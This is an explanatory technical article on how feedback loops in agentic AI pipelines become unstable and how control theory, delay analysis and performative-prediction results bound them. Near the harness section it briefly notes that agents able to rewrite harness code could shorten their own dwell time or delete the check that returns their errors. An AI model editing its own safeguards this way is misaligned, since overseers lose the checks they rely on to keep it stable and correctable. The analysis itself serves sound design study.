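# Feedback loops in agentic AI pipelines: how they become unstable and how they are kept bounded

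## How an agent pipeline's outputs return as its inputs

An agentic pipeline is software in which a language model plans a task, calls tools such as a search engine or a booking system, reads the results and continues, often together with other models. A feedback loop occurs when a system's output changes its later input. Every agentic pipeline has at least one, because the result of each action becomes part of the text the model reads before its next action. Many have several more, through stored memories, scores and later rounds of training.

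Engineers have studied feedback since the steam engine, whose flyball governor closes the throttle when the engine runs too fast. They have long known that feedback can also make a machine oscillate or run away. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies the engineering distinction between open-loop and closed-loop systems to machine learning. A closed-loop system feeds its output back into one or more of its own parts, while an open-loop system does not. Because a language model's output and most of its input are text, an earlier guess can return as input that looks just like evidence.

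### One answer in a customer-support pipeline

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a support system at the home-rental company Airbnb in which most of the routes back are visible. (The "agent" of their title is a human employee who answers customers; "worker" is the less confusing word.)

Suppose a guest asks whether she can get her money back for a stay she cancelled late. The system searches a knowledge base of customer guides, internal policies, workflows, the status of her reservation and past cases. A retrieval model picks 75 candidates, a ranking model cuts them to eight, and a language model writes suggested replies from those. A support worker sees two suggestions, possibly from different models. While answering the guest, the worker records which suggestion is better and by how much, whether they will use it and why, which retrieved documents were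 relevant, and what the search missed. Human reviewers and a language model then compare these labels with what the worker told the guest and flag inconsistencies, such as when a worker rejects a reply for its formatting but then sends the guest a reply with the same formatting.

Filters remove doubtful examples, and the pipeline retrains its retrieval, ranking and generation models on the rest. The retrained models must do well on a curated evaluation set before they return to service.

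Some weeks later, another guest asks a similar question. The first answer helped to shape the models that draft her reply, and if the first case has been added to the historical cases, the search may retrieve it as a precedent. Suppose the first worker accepted a reply containing an outdated refund rule, and no reviewer noticed. The error could then recur through the models' weights or through the retrieved case. At Airbnb, a worker can still catch it before the reply reaches the guest, but a pipeline that replies to guests directly lacks that check.

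### The five return paths and their speeds

A return path is a route by which a pipeline's output becomes its input. Agentic pipelines have five: context, memory, training data, the score, and the outside world.

Context is usually the fastest route by which outputs return as inputs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model produces either a message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and each pass through the loop takes as long as one model call and one tool call, often seconds. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents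 the conversation. In an early version, the model wrote a summary to replace the prompt, so any error in the summary became part of the agent's record of what had happened.

Memory outlasts the conversation. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) puts the path into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$, the agent receives an input $x_t$ and reads from its memory $M_t$ using a rule $R$. The model $\pi$ then produces an action $a_t$ based on the input, what was read from memory, and the agent's goals $g_t$. A second rule, $U$, updates the memory using the input, the action, the environment's response $o_t$ and any reward signal $r_t$. Each action therefore affects the memory used to choose the next one, which is the reason for the paper's warning that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream."

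A memory returns when the next session starts, which may be minutes or days later, and it may return to a different agent. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service in which several agents can share one store, and a log records which agent and session each memory came from. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes over past sessions and reorganises the memories. Developers can let it change the store automatically or review the changes first.

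Training data is traditionally the slow path for outputs to return as inputs. Airbnb's older process took three months to update its models, and the newer one takes weeks. The delay comes from how organisations work, and some have removed most of it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs its test suites. It releases a new version as often as every five hours. For Tab, a model that suggests edits to programmers, Cursor has said that rolling out a version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

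On the score path, an evaluator, which can be a person, program or model, scores an output and so decides what the loop reinforces. A score can steer a pipeline without any training. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which a pass-or-fail signal prompts the model to sample another attempt. Anthropic offers a more detailed form, in which a separate grader checks the work against a written rubric and sends it back with corrections. The grader has its own context window, which keeps the agent's reasoning from influencing it. Both kinds of score arrive during the task. Airbnb's workers took a median of one to two minutes per label, and Cursor's coding model gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Other scores, such as a quarterly satisfaction figure, take months.

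The outside world includes everything that the pipeline's actions change, including other agents. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the environment as a system with a state: an action changes the state, and the environment returns an observation or a reward. For example, a refund moves money, and the guest may or may not reply. When a lead agent splits a job among specialists that work on shared files, one agent's draft becomes another's source and may return to the first agent in altered form. Error messages arrive almost at once, but people can take months to react and may leave no message at all. Pagan and colleagues describe speech-recognition products that work badly for non-native speakers. Those users give up, so the product then receives speech mostly from native speakers, and its makers may not notice the problem because the users who would have complained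 are gone.

These paths run at the same time, and the fast ones repeat many times during each cycle of a slower one. Between two retrainings, a support agent may go through its context loop hundreds of times and write to memory after every case. By the time an error becomes visible in a quarterly figure, it may have passed through all the other paths.

### Decisions forward, outcomes back

In this kind of pipeline, decisions flow forward from the knowledge base through the models to the customer, and outcomes flow back into learning and the metrics. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes the backward flow as a kind of training signal for the whole organisation, in which failed cases, retries, low scores and tool errors all go back to earlier stages. It also identifies the use of business outcomes to refresh the underlying model as the connection that closes the loop. Without that connection,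 a company only deploys a model and observes the results.

Pagan and colleagues count retraining on new data as feedback only when the system's decisions affect which data arrive. A lender that learns about repayment only from the people it lent to has such a loop, since it can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model that retrains every month on data that would have come in anyway is an open-loop system. Airbnb's workers label replies that the current models suggested, so that loop is closed. If the company trained only on answers that workers wrote without seeing a suggestion, that path would be open, or nearly so.

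A pipeline's outputs can also affect the metrics used to evaluate it, which is easier to overlook. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that past decisions can also shape the sample on which a model's makers evaluate it. The usual protection is a held-out set of examples that developers use only for evaluation. Zhao and colleagues split their pilot's labelled cases by time, using nine tenths for training and one tenth for evaluation. This tests whether the models learned something beyond their training examples. However, the evaluation cases came from the same live operation, where workers could see the system's suggestions. If those suggestions had gradually changed what workers regarded as a good answer, the held-out set would have changed too.

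An outside reference is data or a test result that the loop's own outputs cannot change, which is a stricter requirement than being held out. One example is a set of refund questions that policy staff answered from the rulebook before any model had suggested an answer. A held-out set is not an outside reference if the loop's outputs can change it, yet many reassuring numbers depend on treating the two as the same.

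### Gain, delay and the simplest loop

Feedback is corrective when it pushes a system back towards its target, as when a grader returns a wrong refund calculation for another attempt. It is amplifying when it pushes the system further away, as when a support pipeline stores its own refusals and later retrieves them as precedents for refusing. Engineers call these negative and positive feedback respectively, without implying that either is bad or good.

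Loop gain is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop divided by its size at the start. If ten stored cases with a wrong rule lead to five new ones, the gain is 0.5; if they lead to eleven, it is 1.1. Delay is the time, or the number of steps, before an action's consequence affects the next decision. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a narrower quantity, control lag, which is measured only from the point when the harness detects an anomaly. The harness is the software around the model that builds its context, runs its tools and decides when to stop. If an error goes unnoticed for a month and is corrected as soon as it is detected, the control lag is near zero but the delay is a month.

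One line of algebra is enough to show the main behaviours:

$$x_{\text{next}} = a \cdot x + b$$

Let $x$ be the percentage of cases that a support pipeline passes to a human, and suppose each trip round the loop changes $x$ to $ax + b$. A fixed point is a value of $x$ that another trip leaves unchanged. QuantEcon's *Dynamics in One Dimension* derives it as $x^* = b/(1-a)$ when $a \neq 1$. After $t$ trips, the distance from the fixed point is $a^t$ times the starting distance. The size of $a$ is therefore the loop gain, and its sign determines whether a disturbance returns on the same side of the fixed point or the opposite side.

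Suppose the fixed point is 20% and a bad week pushes the figure to 24%. The fixed point stays at 20 if $b$ is 10, −2 and 42 in the three cases, respectively.

| Trips round the loop | a = 0.5 | a = 1.1 | a = −1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 24.4 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 20.5 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 30.4 | 30.4 |

With $a = 0.5$ the disturbance halves on each trip and the loop settles. With $a = 1.1$ it grows by a tenth per trip, which is a small change in the first few rows but takes the figure past 100% on trip 32. With $a = -1.1$ the figure swings above and below the target, a little further each time, and drops below zero on trip 17. The actual percentage cannot go above 100 or below zero. The University of Toronto's *First-order difference equations* makes the same point about a market model, where an unstable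 system eventually reaches a boundary and the linear formula stops applying. In a deployed agent the boundary may be a spending cap, a full context window or an engineer who intervenes.

The three cases also describe a team that adjusts its pipeline each week to close some share $k$ of the gap to the target. The rule is $x_{\text{next}} = x + k(x^* - x)$, which is the same loop with $a = 1 - k$. Closing half the gap gives $a = 0.5$. Correcting by 2.1 times the gap gives $a = -1.1$, so the growing oscillation comes from corrective feedback that is too strong. Only $a = 1.1$, where $k = -0.1$, involves feedback that pushes away from the target. All three cases assume a delay of one trip around the loop, and a longer delay lowers the strongest correction at which the loop stays stable.

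When $a = 1$ and $b \neq 0$, the loop has no fixed point, and the figure moves by $b$ on every trip. If it rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it goes from 20% to 30% in 100 weeks, and nobody would call any single week's change an incident.

Real pipelines are nonlinear, so the simple linear loop can mislead. QuantEcon gives the example $x_{\text{next}} = x^2$, in which values shrink towards zero from a start of 0.9 but grow without limit from a start of 1.1. A developer who tests such a loop only with small disturbances will conclude that it is stable.

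### How these loops fail

Five forms of failure matter for agentic pipelines:

- Runaway, in which a disturbance, a count of actions or a cost grows with each trip until something outside the loop stops it.
- Oscillation, in which behaviour swings from one side of the target to the other, as when complaints about strictness make a pipeline too free with refunds and the losses then make it too strict.
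- Drift, a slow movement of behaviour away from where it started, without any single large failure.
- Loss of variety, in which the outputs grow more alike while the average may still look fine. Model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety in models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output, includes it.
- Failure to stop, in which the agent keeps acting after it has finished the task or after the task has become impossible.

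Unlike runaway, failure to stop does not require anything in the agent's behaviour to grow. Zhang and colleagues call a run stable if its expected distance from the goal never increases from one step to the next, and an agent that repeats the same useless call forever can meet that definition. The signal to stop is often an output of the loop. For example, a Codex turn ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request. Resource use can climb even if the agent's behaviour does not grow. Bolin notes that Codex sends the whole conversation with each request, so the total data sent grows with the square of the number of calls, although caching avoids much of the repeated computation.

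Different kinds of evidence about these failures support different claims. A mathematical result shows what must happen when its assumptions hold, and often gives the exact threshold, but someone has to measure whether a given product meets those assumptions. A controlled experiment can run the same pipeline with a return path connected and then cut, which is the best way to show that the path caused the change. Such experiments tend to be short, and their results are specific to the model and harness tested, because changing the harness changes the loop even if the model stays the same.

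Records of deployed systems show that a failure happened outside the laboratory, with real users and money. They seldom show what would have happened without the loop, and they over-represent sudden, costly or embarrassing failures. Drift and loss of variety will therefore be under-reported, and their absence from incident reports is weak evidence that they are rare. Tests of safeguards show whether a method kept a loop within limits under the disturbances the testers tried. A cap on the number of actions may stop every runaway in such a test but do nothing about drift, which never comes near the cap.

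## What control theory says about gain, delay and switching

The one-line loop in the previous section had a single number, a fixed rule and a delay of one trip around the loop. Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies feedback, also has results for loops without these simplifications. Some results require only a bound on the gain. Others account for delay, and some recent work covers agents that change their own rules while they run.

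### Contraction and the small-gain theorem

Let $F$ be the rule that turns the pipeline's state before a trip round the loop into its state afterwards. $F$ is a contraction if some number $q$ below 1 satisfies

$$|F(x) - F(y)| \le q\,|x - y|$$

for every pair of states $x$ and $y$ in the range where the loop operates, and if $F$ never leads out of that range. In words, two copies of the pipeline that start in different states get closer on every trip, by at least the factor $q$. Such a loop has exactly one fixed point, and after $t$ trips its distance from that point is at most $q^t$ times the starting distance. The rule need not be linear.

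A contraction can still settle at a bad fixed point. For example, a support pipeline could converge on refusing every refund. Noise can also keep a stable loop away from its fixed point. If each trip around the loop adds a new error of up to $w$, the loop can end up as far as $w/(1-q)$ from the fixed point. For errors of up to one percentage point, that distance is 2 points when $q = 0.5$ and 10 points when $q = 0.9$.

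The condition is also stricter than necessary. In the squaring loop of the previous section, starting values of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.64 and 0.81 after one step. The distance between them grows from 0.10 to 0.17, so the rule is not a contraction there, but both values still approach zero as the loop repeats.

The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, covers two components that feed each other, such as an agent that drafts replies and an agent that reviews them. A component has gain $g$ if the size of its output, measured over the whole run, is never more than $g$ times the size of its input. If each component is stable on its own and

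$$g_1 \cdot g_2 < 1,$$

then bounded disturbances from outside produce bounded outputs. Suppose the drafter turns an error in the review comments into a draft error 1.5 times as large, and the reviewer passes on half of any draft error. The product is 0.75. A disturbance of size 1 at the drafter's input then produces a draft error of at most $1.5/(1-0.75) = 6$. If the reviewer passes on 60%, the bound rises to 15, and at 70% the product is above 1 and the theorem gives no bound at all.

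This guarantee is weaker than contraction, because bounded outputs may never settle. But the theorem holds for any delay, since a delay postpones a signal without enlarging it. For example, a loop in which $x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t-d)$ converges to zero for every $d$, though more slowly when $d$ is large.

### How delay turns correction into oscillation

Many corrective loops do not have that form. They carry the old state over in full and then subtract a correction:

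$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t-d)$$

This is the weekly adjustment from the previous section, except that $x$ is now the gap between the pipeline's figure and its target. The team still tries to close a share $k$ of the gap at each step, but its measurement is $d$ steps out of date. With $d = 2$, the team is correcting the gap from two weeks ago and has not yet seen the effect of its last two corrections.

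Suppose the pipeline is on target until a gap of 10 points opens at step 0, and the team closes 80% of whatever gap it sees:

| Step | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −6.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −14.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.5 |

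A correction that works almost at once on fresh data causes oscillations that shrink when the data are one step old and grow when they are two steps old. At step 3 of the last column, the gap is down to 2 points, but the team still sees the old gap of 10 and corrects for that, so the figure overshoots the target.

Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derive the exact limit. Try a solution of the form $x(t) = z^t$, which requires $z^d(z-1) = -k$. At the edge of stability the swings neither grow nor shrink, so $z$ has size 1 and can only be a rotation by some angle $\theta$ per step. Matching the angles on the two sides gives $\theta = \pi/(2d+1)$, and matching the sizes gives

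$$k = 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4d+2}\right).$$

Below this value the loop settles. A second, lower limit applies if the loop must not overshoot at all. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) links the bound $d^d/(d+1)^{d+1}$ to solutions that eventually keep one sign, which means that the gap closes from one side. Under some technical conditions, this bound also applies to corrections whose strength and delay vary, as long as the delay never exceeds $d$.

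| Delay d | Closes from one side if k is at most | Settles if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.285 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.149 |

The angle $\theta$ also helps in estimating the delay. At the limit, one full swing takes $4d+2$ steps, so if a figure is corrected weekly and rises and falls every ten weeks, that is a hint that the corrections use information two weeks old.

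Giladi and colleagues used this formula for neural-network training spread over many machines, where each machine computes its correction to the weights from a copy made before the other machines' latest changes. They trained an image classifier without delay until its weights settled, then introduced a delay and varied the learning rate, which corresponds to $k$. Above a certain rate the weights moved away from where they had settled, and this threshold fell in inverse proportion to the delay, as the formula predicts. In a separate comparison with a delay of 32 updates, a network trained at the unadjusted rate scored 10% on a ten-category test, the score expected from guessing. Reducing the rate in proportion to the delay raised the score to 88.6%, against 90.4% for comparable training without delay. So a linear calculation made near a fixed point can predict the threshold of a large nonlinear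 system, at least when researchers can compute how steeply that system responds, which they usually cannot do for an agent reading text.

Language-model agents do have trouble with delay, though. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had them play the Beer Game, a teaching simulation from the 1960s. Every week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Shipments typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees customer demand. The researchers ran the game 30 times with the same demand and a small model, Qwen-3 4B, in all four roles, so every difference between runs came from the agents. The retailer's orders varied little between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely, and the variation at each firm grew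 over the weeks.

Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 sampled answers for each order did not help, which suggests that the problem lies in the agents' ordering policy rather than in random sampling noise. Long and colleagues report that off-the-shelf models overreact to backlogs and overlook stock that is already on its way. Overlooking that stock is the mistake in the $d = 2$ column. The same agents' costs were on average 77% lower than those of student teams, so an average would have hidden the problem. The growth upstream is not strictly loop gain, because an order travelling up the chain has not made a round trip. The growth over time at one firm is closer to loop gain, but 25 weeks are too few to tell a runaway from a swing that would level off.

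### Five levels of agency and one decay margin

An agent can also change the rule by which it acts, and none of the results so far allow for that. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define agency as authority to change parts of the control system during operation. This differs from autonomy. A thermostat that runs for years on one fixed rule is autonomous but has no agency in their sense. They distinguish five levels, each of which includes the ones below it (the support examples are illustrations):

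- Level 1: the agent follows a fixed rule, such as answering refund questions with a fixed model and prompt.
- Level 2: it adapts its parameters or its memory.
- Level 3: it chooses among tools or strategies that its designers supplied, such as a strict and a lenient refund procedure.
- Level 4: it rearranges the workflow, for example by inserting a fraud check before the reply.
- Level 5: it revises its goals and generates new designs, for example by deciding to minimise repeat contacts instead of refunds.

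Each of these mechanisms has a standard stability analysis when it occurs alone. Eslami and Yu analyse them together, using a Lyapunov function $V$, a number that measures how far the system is from its target and is zero only there. While nothing else changes, $V$ shrinks at a rate of at least $\gamma$. Everything the agent changes uses up some of that rate, and the system is certain to converge if some is left:

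$$L_\theta\rho + \frac{\ln \nu_\sigma}{\tau_{a,\sigma}} + L_d\eta + \frac{\ln \nu_c}{\tau_{a,c}} + \beta\bar\tau < \gamma$$

| Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\rho$, $L_\theta$ | Fastest rate at which the agent adapts its parameters, and the decay rate lost per unit of that speed |
| $\eta$, $L_d$ | The same two quantities for revising goals and designs |
| $\bar\tau$, $\beta$ | Longest total delay from computation, tools and decisions, and the decay rate lost per unit of delay |
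| $\nu_\sigma$, $\tau_{a,\sigma}$ | Largest factor by which $V$ can jump when the agent switches strategy, and the average time between switches |
| $\nu_c$, $\tau_{a,c}$ | The same two quantities for changes to the workflow |

Eslami and Yu call this inequality a stability budget. It contains logarithms because the effects of successive switches multiply. If each switch can multiply $V$ by 2, ten switches can multiply it by 1,024, and the total decay between switches has to exceed that growth. Switching can cause this growth even when every strategy is stable on its own, because a state that is close to the target by one strategy's measure may be far away by another's. An agent that always picks the strategy that looks best at the moment can therefore drive the system away from its target.

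The average time between switches is called the average dwell time, $\tau_a$. More precisely, the number of switches in any period of length $T$ must be at most $N_0 + T/\tau_a$, which allows an occasional burst of up to about $N_0$ switches but not a sustained one.

In one example, the decay rate is 1.0, the adaptation term $L_\theta\rho$ is 0.2, the delay term $\beta\bar\tau$ is 0.3 and the jump factor is 2, with no goal revision or workflow changes. The remaining margin is 0.5, so the agent must wait on average at least $\ln 2/0.5 \approx 1.39$ time units between switches. If slower tools raise the delay term to 0.45, the margin drops to 0.35 and the minimum average wait rises to about 1.98. Adding a goal-revision term of 0.15 instead would have the same effect. If the delay term reaches 0.8, the margin is zero and no waiting time restores the guarantee.

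### Hysteresis, and what the simulations tested

Hysteresis can enforce the wait without a clock. The agent computes a score $s$ that compares two strategies. It adopts the first when $s$ rises to $h$, adopts the second when $s$ falls to $-h$, and keeps its current strategy in between. The score must therefore change by $2h$ to cause a switch back. If it never changes faster than $M$ per time unit, switches are at least $2h/M$ time units apart. With $M = 0.5$, a threshold of $h = 0.35$ gives a minimum wait of 1.4 time units, just enough for the example above. The drawback is that the agent sometimes keeps a strategy after the other one has become slightly better.

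The proof assumes that the score changes smoothly. A language model that rereads a case may move its score from −0.5 to 0.5 in a single step, in which case the band's guarantee no longer holds. A timer that blocks a second switch within a set period would be more dependable.

Eslami and Yu simulate a system of two variables that switches between two linear rules, each stable alone, with no language model involved. They calculate from estimated constants that, without delay or adaptation, the system needs a dwell time above 1.30 seconds to guarantee stability. They report the observed boundary as about 1.2 seconds in the text and about 1.35 in a figure caption. If the caption is right, some systems diverge at dwell times slightly above 1.30 seconds despite the guarantee, presumably because the estimated constants were slightly off. As delay increased, the required dwell time rose, as the theory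 predicts. In another test, frequent switching between two control architectures made a system diverge, although each was stable alone and infrequent switching did no harm.

Eslami and Yu show two runs for the whole budget. One has a margin of 0.217 and converges, and the other has a margin of −4.662 and diverges. The second run is so far over budget that it is little help in locating the boundary. In the equations as printed, the adapting parameter follows the state but does not affect it, so neither run tests the adaptation term. Eslami and Yu call the sign of the margin a reliable early warning of instability. That seems too strong, because they show only two runs and their condition does not imply that every system over budget diverges.

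There is a little evidence from loops that include a language model. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) simulates a policy to reduce loneliness in a population. In one version, fixed formulas change the policy by at most 0.05 at a time, then wait seven days before changing it again. In another, a language model sets the parameters freely. The formulas did better by 11.7%, and their results varied less between runs (a standard deviation of 0.020 against 0.025). The language model did slightly worse than a policy that never changed. The first version combined the formulas, the cap and the wait, so the experiment cannot show how much the wait contributed. Oscillation also appears in an experiment on clinical prompt optimisation, which is discussed with the loops steered by a score.

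### Whether anyone can fill in the budget for a language model

An operator can read part of the budget from logs: how long the tools take, how often the agent switches strategy, and how often a new version ships. The rest consists of coefficients, such as how much a second of delay reduces the decay rate, and nobody has a method for measuring these for a language model. Eslami and Yu say that checking the bounds may be hard for such systems, and they set the ambiguity of language-based inputs to zero. A more basic difficulty is that $V$ has to measure distance from the target, and it's unclear what that distance would be for a half-finished refund case with forty messages of context.

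*Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) applies control theory to choosing what goes into an agent's context. It offers experimental evidence rather than a Lyapunov guarantee because the system it controls is a language model with fixed weights but random outputs. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey language models that control physical and networked machinery. They recommend using the model as a slow supervisor that sets goals and limits for a fast conventional controller. A slow answer then counts as a delay, and a failed call counts as a lost message, after which the machine keeps its last setting. A wrong answer counts as a disturbance whose size is probably bounded. If the fast controller tolerates such disturbances, the whole system stays within a limited distance of its target, and that limit grows with the model's errors and the time between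 calls.

Du and Chan describe this result as "a design template, not a theorem", and they name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Even the template requires an inner controller with a proven margin, like the one in a robot arm. A pipeline that only reads and writes text usually has no such layer.

The budget is also a sufficient but not necessary condition. A pipeline that exceeds it may still run well, as the squaring loop does when started at 0.9. When several agents share a loop, one may control the adaptation rate and another the switching, so no single agent can check the sum.

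Still, the inequality can rank some designs even when $\beta$ and $L_\theta$ are unknown. A longer delay leaves less margin whatever $\beta$ is, so a team that adds a slow tool should make its agent switch strategies less often. The same applies to a team that lets its agent learn faster. The ranking is partial because whether halving the delay helps more than halving the adaptation rate depends on $\beta$ and $L_\theta$. It also ranks designs by the strength of their guarantee, and a stronger guarantee usually but not always goes with better behaviour. The ranking is probably still of modest use, since teams often choose tool latency, memory updates and switching rules separately, and the inequality shows that all three affect the same margin.

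### The harness as the controller

Most of those choices are made in the harness, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness is therefore the controller. In their formal description, the model receives only $c(s_t)$, the part of the pipeline's state $s_t$ that the harness puts into the prompt. Information carries over between calls only if the harness feeds it back, and the model can correct an error only if the harness returns evidence of it. A better model makes fewer errors, but correcting the remaining ones still depends on what the harness returns.

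Their experiment crosses three models with three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks, with two runs in each cell. The minimal harness keeps the whole history and has no recovery. The improved one compresses the context, simplifies the tools and retries failed calls. The full one adds checks at every step, detects repeated actions and can roll back to an earlier state. The percentages of tasks solved were:

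| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. Zhang and colleagues report that the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as the model, which is about 2.8 times as large a spread in percentage points. This ratio depends heavily on the study's design. They picked three models because a public leaderboard rated them almost equal, and they built three harnesses to differ. If one model had been much weaker, the choice of model could easily have mattered more than the choice of harness, and they restrict their claim to models of similar ability.

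The grid shows that the harness affects how many tasks an agent completes, but not that it makes the loop stable. Zhang and colleagues did not measure stability, context drift or control lag on these runs. They propose a more direct test, which is to make small changes to the order of the retrieved text or to the numbers in tool outputs and see whether the harness damps or amplifies them, but they have not run it. Their logs do fit the control account. The improved harness produced fewer malformed outputs and less repeated exploration, and the full harness caught failed edits and ineffective test commands that the improved one had sometimes counted as progress.

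These papers also disagree about which part of the system is being controlled. Eslami and Yu treat the agent as the controller of a physical system whose natural decay supplies $\gamma$, while Zhang and colleagues treat the harness as the controller of the model. In the second case, the decay has to come from the harness's own checks and retries, so a pipeline without them has little stability margin.

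The division between harness and model works best when the agent cannot edit the harness. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* lists two systems from 2026, Meta-Harness and HyperAgents, in which an agent proposes or rewrites harness code. Such an agent can shorten its own waiting period (the dwell time) or delete the check that returns its errors. The dwell time then protects the loop only if the agent cannot edit the code that enforces it.

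## Mathematical results on learning from data that decisions have shaped

Retraining changes an agent's rule more slowly than switching strategies does. The pipeline's decisions affect the data that the next model learns from. Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. If she defaults, the next model trains on a default that the first one helped to cause. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and work out the conditions under which repeated retraining converges.

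Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results from deploying that model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss on a case $z$. Retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the current model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns it unchanged, which makes it a fixed point of $G$. Whether retraining gets there depends on three constants:

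- Sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can shift per unit change in $\theta$. The measure of the shift is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the cases of one distribution to turn it into the other.
- Strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss as a function of $\theta$. If $\gamma$ is above zero, the loss is a bowl with a single lowest point, and its slope grows by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance from there.
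- Smoothness $\beta$ is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit change in either $\theta$ or the data.

The theorem is that for any two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$|G(\theta) - G(\theta')| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,|\theta - \theta'|.$$

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining is a contraction in the sense of the previous section, so it converges to a unique stable model from any start. The proof starts with two models that differ by $d$, which produce data that differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. At the best model for the second set of data, the slope of the loss on that data is zero, so the slope on the first set is at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the slope grows by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance, the best model for the first set is at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ away. If the ratio $\beta\varepsilon/\gamma$ is 0.5, seven retrainings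 are enough to reduce the distance from the stable model by a factor of 100, but it can take 44 if the ratio is 0.9.

### The smallest example, and what each assumption prevents

Suppose the bank's model is a single number, the predicted default rate in percent. The actual rate is $m + \varepsilon\theta$, so each predicted point adds $\varepsilon$ points through higher interest. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average outcome, and retraining gives

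$$\theta_{\text{next}} = m + \varepsilon\theta.$$

This is the one-line loop from the first section, with $\varepsilon$ as the loop gain and a fixed point at $m/(1-\varepsilon)$. For squared error $\beta = \gamma$, so the theorem's limit on $\varepsilon$ is 1. If $m$ is 4% and the first model learns from data collected before any predictions, it predicts 4%. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the next models predict 6%, 7% and 7.5%, approaching 8%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, they predict 8%, 12% and 16%, and no stable model exists. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, they predict 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5%. The formula still gives a fixed point, at −20%, but retraining moves the predictions away from it.

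Sensitivity does not depend on the direction of the effect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest road after a concert, so that drivers fill it and it stops being the fastest. The prediction pushes the outcome the opposite way, so successive models overshoot, as in the first section's loop with a negative $a$. The limit on $\varepsilon$ is the same in either direction.

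Perdomo and colleagues show that the theorem needs each of its assumptions. Without curvature, retraining can fail to converge however small $\varepsilon$ is. Take the loss $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome $y$ be $\varepsilon\theta$. If $y$ is slightly positive, the best model is −1, which makes $y$ negative, and then the best model is 1. The models alternate forever because a loss without curvature is lowest at an extreme, and a tiny change in the data can switch which one. A loss with a sharp kink breaks the smoothness assumption, and in their example the model alternates between 2 and $-1/(2\varepsilon)$.

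The data can also change abruptly when a prediction changes only slightly. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then produces 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, and no stable model exists. Such abrupt changes arise when an institution acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold get extra help, and the graduation rate changes abruptly at that threshold. A support pipeline that sends every case with a confidence score below 0.8 to a human also has such a cutoff.

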